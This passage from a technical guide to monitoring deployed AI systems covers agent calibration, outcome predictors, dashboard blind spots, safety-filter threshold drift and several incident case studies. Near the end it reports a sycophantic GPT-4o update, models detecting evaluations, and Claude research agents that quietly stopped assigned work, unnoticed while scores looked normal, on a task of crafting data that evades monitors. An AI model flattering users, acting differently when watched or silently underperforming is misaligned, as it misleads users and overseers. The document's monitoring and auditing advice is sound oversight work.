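Most of the fall in ECE came from learning the base rate. Average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while 5.7% of steps belonged to successful trajectories. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained versions scored 0.044 to 0.054. (About 20% of trajectories succeeded. The share of steps is lower because failed trajectories were roughly four times as long, which also gives them more weight in any average over steps.)

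The gain in AUC is better evidence that the agent learned something about its chances of success. The last column shows that the trained agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, often from the first step, but no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Its confidence could therefore help a team decide which tasks to give to a person, but not which attempts to abandon. In a second simulation, TextWorld, training did help the agent tell such attempts apart in the early steps. Each of the four ALFWorld versions was trained only once, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance.

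### Applying an outcome predictor to unfamiliar agents

A separate model can also monitor an agent and predict the outcome. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses such predictions to save money by stopping test runs once their results seem clear. How well this works depends on the task. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a predictor with a 90% confidence threshold stopped 45% of runs early on one benchmark, with 84% accuracy, and 37% on another, with 90% accuracy. On a third benchmark, its accuracy was near chance.

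New agents appear constantly, so such a predictor will often be used on agents that were not in its training data. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, September 2026) tested whether its confidence stays calibrated on these unseen agents. The audit used 4,989 trajectories from 10 models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues from GitHub.

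The predictor used the *EarlyEval* design. One part estimates the probability of success and another estimates the probability of failure, both from the text of the agent's actions and the feedback it received. The predictor stops the trajectory as soon as either probability reaches 95%. Cao trained it on nine models, applied it to the tenth, and repeated this for each model.

The predictor stopped 2,822 trajectories and was right about 93% of them. Its average confidence was 1.9 percentage points too high for predicted successes and 10.6 points too high for predicted failures.

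Some of that error came from differences in how often the models succeed. Cao used each model's real success rate to correct for this, adding a constant to the log-odds as in the lender's label-shift correction. That reduced the gap for predicted failures to 4.2 points but barely changed the gap for predicted successes. Operators of a live system would not know the success rate in advance, so the correction only helps diagnose the error.

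The remaining differences between models could have arisen because each model's predictor was trained slightly differently. To rule this out, Cao left out two models at a time, trained one predictor on the other eight and applied it to both. Across all pairs, the median difference between the two models' gaps was 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures. Both were below the five-point threshold Cao had set in advance for a broad problem. But the confidence interval for failures extended to 6.4 points, so the audit doesn't rule out a broad difference for them.

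The predictor was overconfident by a large, lasting margin in two cases: when it predicted that gpt-5-mini would succeed and when it predicted that claude-opus-4.6 would fail.

| Gap between confidence and outcomes | gpt-5-mini, predicted success | claude-opus-4.6, predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before correcting for the success rate | 0.186 | 0.111 |
| After correction | 0.142 | 0.105 |
| Median across pairs, corrected | 0.138 | 0.111 |
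| 95% confidence interval for the median | 0.117 to 0.159 | 0.051 to 0.149 |
| Each half of the tasks | 0.118 and 0.149 | 0.087 and 0.114 |
| Stopping thresholds from 0.90 to 0.975 | 0.113 to 0.170 | 0.111 to 0.137, with too few stops at 0.975 |
| Second benchmark | No stops to measure | 0.062 (−0.109 to 0.256) |

The gap had the same sign in all nine usable pairs for gpt-5-mini and all eight for claude-opus-4.6, so it didn't depend on which other models were in the training data. But every pair used the same trajectories from the model in question, so the pairs aren't independent evidence. The agreement between the two halves of the tasks is stronger evidence that the gaps are real.

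Only about 10% of the predicted successes belonged to gpt-5-mini, but it accounted for roughly 51 of the 132 that were wrong. The overall figures would not have shown this, and anyone who used the predictor to compare models would have overrated gpt-5-mini.

Cao then repeated the analysis on TerminalBench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, using 15,889 trajectories from 29 models. All the models used the same scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). The predictor never reached 95% confidence that gpt-5-mini would succeed, so Cao could not measure that model's gap. For claude-opus-4.6, there were 45 predicted failures, and the confidence interval for the gap includes both zero and the original value of 0.11. These results don't confirm the two gaps or show that they are specific to SWE-bench. The audit also didn't identify what caused them.

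### Checking an agent in use

A team should recheck calibration whenever the model or its scaffold changes. The two lasting gaps in the audit show that a threshold can work for most agents but be unsafe for a new one. The HLE result shows that new tasks can cause an even larger error even when the AUC stays the same. The recheck need not take many labels. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA data, recalibrating with 25 labelled trajectories improved on the agent's stated confidence in about three quarters of trials, and with 200 it almost always did, though more labels did not improve the ranking.

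Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's attempts and steps together. The ALFWorld test of Qwen produced about 17,000 confidence values from 512 trajectories on 134 games. Values from the same trajectory share an outcome, and attempts at the same game share its difficulty. Treating every step as independent could make the standard error nearly six times too small, even before allowing for repeated games, and ordinary fluctuations would then look like drift.

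Results should be reported separately for each agent and stage, along with the number of trajectories and whether confidence was too high or too low. Stages should be defined by something known at the time, such as steps 41 to 50, because nobody can tell in advance when a trajectory is 90% complete. Late stages often have few trajectories, but they should still be included because they had the largest errors in the HotpotQA test.

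A monitor that stops trajectories early also needs a holdout group, in this case a random share that it lets continue to the end.

Running a fixed set of tasks several times also helps. Suppose an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. After an update, it solves each task half of the time. Its average success rate is still 50%, but users can no longer rely on it for any of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a consistency score that would fall from 1 to 0 here. For each task, the score doubles the success rate, subtracts 1 and squares the result, then averages over tasks. The paper reports it alongside calibration, AUC and the Brier score. It finds that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even as accuracy rose.

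## Auditing an oversight dashboard for what it would miss

The people responsible for an AI system, such as a hospital board or a bank's risk committee, often see only its dashboard. The engineers who chose the charts on it had particular failures in mind. An auditor can test the dashboard by naming, for each chart, a way the system could get worse without changing that chart. If no other chart would change either, the dashboard would miss that decline.

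| Panel | Decay it shows | Decay it misses | Cheapest addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime and latency | Outages and slow responses | Wrong answers that arrive on time | A graded random sample of live outputs |
| Fixed benchmark scores | A new version that is worse at the tested tasks | Faults on routes the test doesn't use, new topics, outdated facts | The same questions, sent through the public service |
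| Average accuracy | More errors across the board | Errors offset by a rarer event, faults in a small slice of traffic | The accuracy of always giving the commonest answer, and a split by version and route |
| AUC of a safety classifier | Harmful and harmless requests becoming harder to tell apart | Scores that drift relative to the threshold | Misses and false alarms at the threshold in use |
| Flag rate at a fixed threshold | A sudden jump in scores or in harmful traffic | Changes that cancel out, traffic that never reaches the filter | Test requests with known answers, and a count of requests scored |
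| User ratings | Faults that annoy users | Faults that users enjoy or can't recognise | Expert review of randomly chosen conversations |
| Scores from an AI judge | Faults that the judge recognises | A change in the judge | A frozen set of answers with human labels |
| Input drift | New kinds of case | Concept drift with unchanged inputs | A few fresh labels at regular intervals |
| Calibration | Probabilities that no longer match outcomes | Confidence and accuracy falling together | Mean confidence and accuracy on the same chart |

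Averaging causes several of these gaps. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice on the company's status page, comes with a warning that the availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and error types. A model with 1% of the traffic could fail half its requests and combined availability would still be 99.5%.

Fixed benchmarks have two further weaknesses. Some have become too easy. Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in capability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and a model that is more capable than a test requires could probably lose some ability without scoring lower. Rao and colleagues also point out that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in normal use.

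### Safety filters with a fixed threshold

A safety filter gives each request a score and flags those above a threshold. The AUC can't show how many harmful requests get through, because scores can fall below a fixed threshold without changing order, as the halved scores in the running example did. Smaller drops let fewer harmful requests through but are harder to notice.

Suppose a filter scores 100,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. The filter flags everything above 2.

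| Situation | AUC | Flag rate | Harmful requests missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0.98 | 3.1% | 159 | 2,252 | 27% |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.3% | 309 | 615 | 53% |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 0.98 | 7.5% | 67 | 6,614 | 12% |
| Harmful requests triple | 0.98 | 4.7% | 476 | 2,207 | 53% |
| Harmful requests triple and every score falls by 0.35 | 0.98 | 3.1% | 774 | 911 | 71% |

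When every score falls by 0.5, the filter misses nearly twice as many harmful requests. The staff who review flags would probably think the filter had improved, because they see fewer flags and more than half of them are justified. In the last row, the flag rate is the same as at launch, but the filter misses almost five times as many harmful requests.

A drop in the flag rate can also be deliberate. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for its Claude Fable 5 model to flag many fewer benign requests. On a chart, this change would look much like a downward drift in scores, so the chart should mark every change to the classifier.

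The simplest check is to send the filter requests whose correct treatment is already known. Given 100 harmful requests similar to those in live traffic, the filter would catch about 84 at launch and 69 after the scores fell by 0.5, a gap of four standard errors. The test requests must include borderline cases. If they were so blatant that their scores centred on 5, the filter would catch more than 99% of them before and after the drift, so the test would show only that the filter was running. A similar set of harmless requests measures false alarms.

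Test requests go out of date as attackers change their methods, so a team also needs labels from live traffic below the threshold. With a random sample, reviewers would have to label many requests to find a few harmful ones, because only about 1.6 of every 1,000 unflagged requests are harmful at launch. The rate rises to 10 per 1,000 for scores between 1 and 2, and that band contains 136 of the 159 misses. Reviewers should draw most of their sample from that band and the rest from all lower scores, in case harmful requests have started to score lower.

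### When the judge changes

Many dashboards for language models show the share of answers that a second model, the judge, accepts as correct. Call the true accuracy a. If the judge accepts a share r of the correct answers and a share w of the wrong ones, the dashboard shows

r × a + w × (1 − a).

The assistant from the running example is right 80% of the time. Its judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so the dashboard shows 78%. Then the team switches to a more lenient judge that accepts 97% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. At about the same time, the assistant's true accuracy falls to 70%. The dashboard now shows 77%, a drop of only one point when accuracy has fallen by ten.

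To detect shifts in how the judge model scores answers, a team can keep a fixed set of a few hundred answers with human labels and run the judge on it whenever the judge model or its prompt changes. Because the answers and labels stay the same, any change in the results comes from the judge. The set needs to include the answers themselves, not just the questions. If the assistant answered the questions again each time, a change in the results could come from either the assistant or the judge.

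The share of answers on which judge and humans agree is not a good enough summary. At an accuracy of 80%, the first judge above agrees with humans 94% of the time and the lenient one 92%, which looks like a harmless difference. The team should report r and w separately. It can then correct the dashboard with

a = (score − w) / (r − w),

which gives (0.769 − 0.30) / (0.97 − 0.30) = 0.70 for the second judge. A good audit set contains about as many wrong answers as right ones, because w is hard to estimate otherwise. With 80 wrong answers its standard error is about five percentage points, and with 200 it is about three.

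The correction assumes that the judge is as good on current answers as on the stored ones. A new version of the assistant may make errors that are harder to spot, so experts should also label a small random sample of current answers, as in the method that combines human and model labels to set alarms.

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three overlapping bugs in August and September caused a failure that users noticed before the company's evaluations detected it.

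| Bug | Effect | Models and dates | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long documents | Sonnet 4, from August 5 | Fix on September 4, in place everywhere by September 18 |
| Output corruption | Tokens that should almost never appear got a high probability, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Rollback on September 2 |
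| Faulty token selection | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5, from August 25 or 26; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 traffic | Rollback for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and Opus 3 on September 12, then Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

The routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. The error was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.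 Anthropic gives traffic shares only for this bug.

In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a fault related to the token-selection bug. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but removing it exposed a deeper bug in the compiler that prepares the code for Google's chips. Whether the bug appeared depended on irrelevant details, such as which operations ran just before it or whether a debugging tool was on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

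Before each release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group first. Anthropic gives several reasons these checks weren't enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. The evaluations were noisy. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong, and the complaints seemed contradictory because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase to that day's traffic change.

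Afterwards, the company developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters, switched to an exact method of selecting tokens, and promised better tools for investigating user reports. One commenter in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) objected that the plan relied too much on evaluations and seemed to lack ordinary unit tests. This seems at least partly right for the token-selection bug, because a test that compares the fast method's output with the exact answer doesn't need a large sample, although it could still have missed a bug this erratic.

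A calibration panel would probably not have caught the routing error in its first weeks. Suppose the wrong servers lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points and left the model's confidence unchanged. With 0.8% of traffic misrouted, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy would grow by 0.24 points, and detecting that at three standard errors would take roughly 190,000 graded answers. In the worst hour, when 16% was misrouted, it would take about 470, all from that hour. If the panel had shown each type of server separately, about a dozen graded answers from misrouted requests would have been enough. The split by server type matters most here, because a plain accuracy chart with the same split would have worked about as well.

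For the other two bugs, the answer depends on how the team measures confidence. The corrupted tokens had a high probability, so confidence based on token probabilities would have been too high on those answers. But an answer with a stray Thai word isn't necessarily wrong, and a grader might have accepted it. The token-selection bug would have pushed the model towards less probable tokens, which might have lowered its measured confidence along with its accuracy. In that case, mean confidence would have been a better warning than calibration.

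### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next failure began outside the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around it:

- On March 4, the default "reasoning effort" went from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. This affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until April 7.
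- On March 26, an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour instead cleared it at every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it was doing what it did. This affected the same two models until April 10.
- On April 16, a new instruction told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more. This affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 until April 20.

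Anthropic says that each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the overall effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline. It does not say how large each slice was. Anthropic's API was unaffected, so anyone who monitored only the model would have found nothing wrong, while a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD was calling Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026).

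Each change got through testing for a different reason. Evaluations of the lower effort setting showed a slight loss of intelligence on most tasks, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for speed. This was more a misjudgement of what users wanted than a failure of measurement. The bug in clearing old reasoning got past code reviews, automated tests and staff use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week. The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing. The team later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

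A latency panel would have been misleading. The lower effort setting was meant to make responses faster, and shorter answers usually take less time to write, so two of the three harmful changes could have looked like improvements. The second change, which cleared the reasoning at every turn, may have been visible in the operating data because it prevented Claude Code from reusing stored input. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of how often resumed sessions could reuse stored input might have revealed the bug before anyone graded an answer.

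Calibration would have helped little here too. If the model had lowered its confidence to match its reduced thinking, the panel would have stayed level after March 4. Losing its earlier reasoning might well have made the model overconfident, but only sessions that had been idle were affected, so the overall chart would have diluted the effect. The length limit would have produced a gap of three standard errors after about 1,200 graded tasks, assuming the 3% drop meant three percentage points and confidence stayed the same. That change was live for four days, and few teams grade coding tasks that quickly.

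Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. It will also hold any change that could reduce intelligence for a waiting period, then release it gradually. Anthropic also tested its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

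OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a similar problem. After users complained of declining quality, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team had found no single large cause, only shifts in behaviour and several smaller faults. At least one fault remained, according to Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*: a regression introduced in a release on October 1, 2025 and not fixed until January 2026. Programs that Codex started could get different settings from those in the user's terminal, and then fell back to other behaviour without an obvious error message. Fitch adds that the regression could be reproduced only in release builds and with certain setups. Tests on a development build would have missed it, and a calibration panel would have been unlikely to isolate it unless the results were split by version and setup.

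### A worse model that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

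Before launch, the offline evaluations were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI launched based on the user signals and later called this the wrong decision.

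A larger A/B test would not have helped, since it would only have confirmed more precisely that users liked the new version. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses to the training reward, and the A/B test looked at the same kind of feedback. If training pushes a model towards answers that people approve of, a rise in approval is weak evidence that the answers got better.

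Measuring calibration would not have caught this failure, because an assistant can encourage a bad decision without stating anything false. A panel that predicted thumbs-up ratings could have been perfectly calibrated and still missed it. The dashboard needed a test for the behaviour itself. One easy test is to pose the same question twice, with the user taking opposite sides, and count how often the assistant's answer changes to match the user's side.

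OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. It also said that behaviour problems could now block a launch on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests looked good. This gives more weight to people's impressions, which are harder to audit than a score but were right in this case.

### A filter that was not running

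A flag rate of zero can mean there is nothing to flag or nobody is checking. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that this traffic included about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers had no record to find.

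When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. As described, though, staff read only conversations that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so their review can't show how many harmful ones the search missed. A random sample of unflagged conversations, weighted toward the most suspicious, would have helped estimate that number.

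No metric based on the filter's scores, including calibration, would have revealed the gap, because there were no scores. The simplest protection is to count the requests served and scored on every route and raise an alarm if the two counts differ. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosure, also recommends regularly sending known violations through the filter and keeping the logging separate from the switch that turns off blocking. Both would have worked only if someone had applied them to the contractor platforms, which Anthropic's February risk report had not considered as a source of risk.

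The same commentary describes a failure among Claude agents doing research for Anthropic. Their task was to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would cause a model to misbehave. One agent had misgivings and wrote in the agents' shared notebook that it would stop looking for new techniques and only polish the existing ones. Others followed. The automated scores still looked normal, and three days passed before someone thought progress was slow and opened the notebook. A calibrated estimate of whether the output would score well would also have missed this, because the agents' output still scored normally.

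### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance doesn't yet specify which panels a dashboard should have. Rao and colleagues, writing for NIST, concluded from three workshops and 87 papers that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage. They mainly document open problems, including how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks, and report that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods.

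Their six categories can still help an auditor find gaps in a dashboard. The categories are operation, functionality, human factors, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on people. Most of the nine panels in the first table belong to the first two. The sycophantic GPT-4o would have looked healthy in both, which is a reason to ask what a dashboard measures about the system's effect on its users. Their definition of monitoring also covers components that interact directly with an AI system, so the Claude Code changes were within scope even though the model had not changed.

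Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life according to a written plan, but the article itself doesn't prescribe AUC, calibration or any other metric either. A provider could therefore have a plan that looks complete but covers only the metrics least likely to change as the system degrades.

### A minimal dashboard and an order of checks

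A small team can cover most of these gaps with five panels in addition to uptime and latency:

- the number of requests served and the number that each filter or grader processed, by route
- accuracy, mean confidence, reliability and AUC on a random sample of live cases, by version and route, with the number of cases
- misses and false alarms at every threshold that triggers an action
- results on a frozen audit set, both for the deployed system and for the judge
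- user complaints over time, with every change to the model, prompt, servers, filter or judge marked on the same chart

For a model that predicts an event, such as a loan default, the second panel should show the base rate and mean prediction instead of accuracy and mean confidence. The fifth panel takes almost no effort to add, and with it the team might have linked the complaints of August 29, 2025 to that day's traffic change much sooner.

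An auditor can then work from the cheapest checks to the most expensive:

1. List every route by which people reach the system, including contractors, partner clouds and internal tools. Compare requests served with requests checked on each. A route that is missing from the dashboard is a finding in itself.
2. Send test cases with known answers through the public version of the product, and confirm that the filters respond and that the logs record it.
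3. Find out what has changed in the measurement since the reference period. If the judge, the threshold or the definition of an outcome is different, rerun the frozen set before interpreting any trend.
4. Compare the mean prediction with the observed rate, then look at the calibration slope and the AUC. Do this for each version and route that has enough cases, and check whether treatment or refusals have distorted the outcomes.
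5. Read some raw outputs. Choose them at random, add a batch from just below each threshold, and compare them with recent complaints.
6. Ask the team to replay old data with a deliberate fault, such as halved scores, a missing input or a more lenient judge. Record which alarm goes off and after how many cases. If none does, the team has found a gap without waiting for a real failure.
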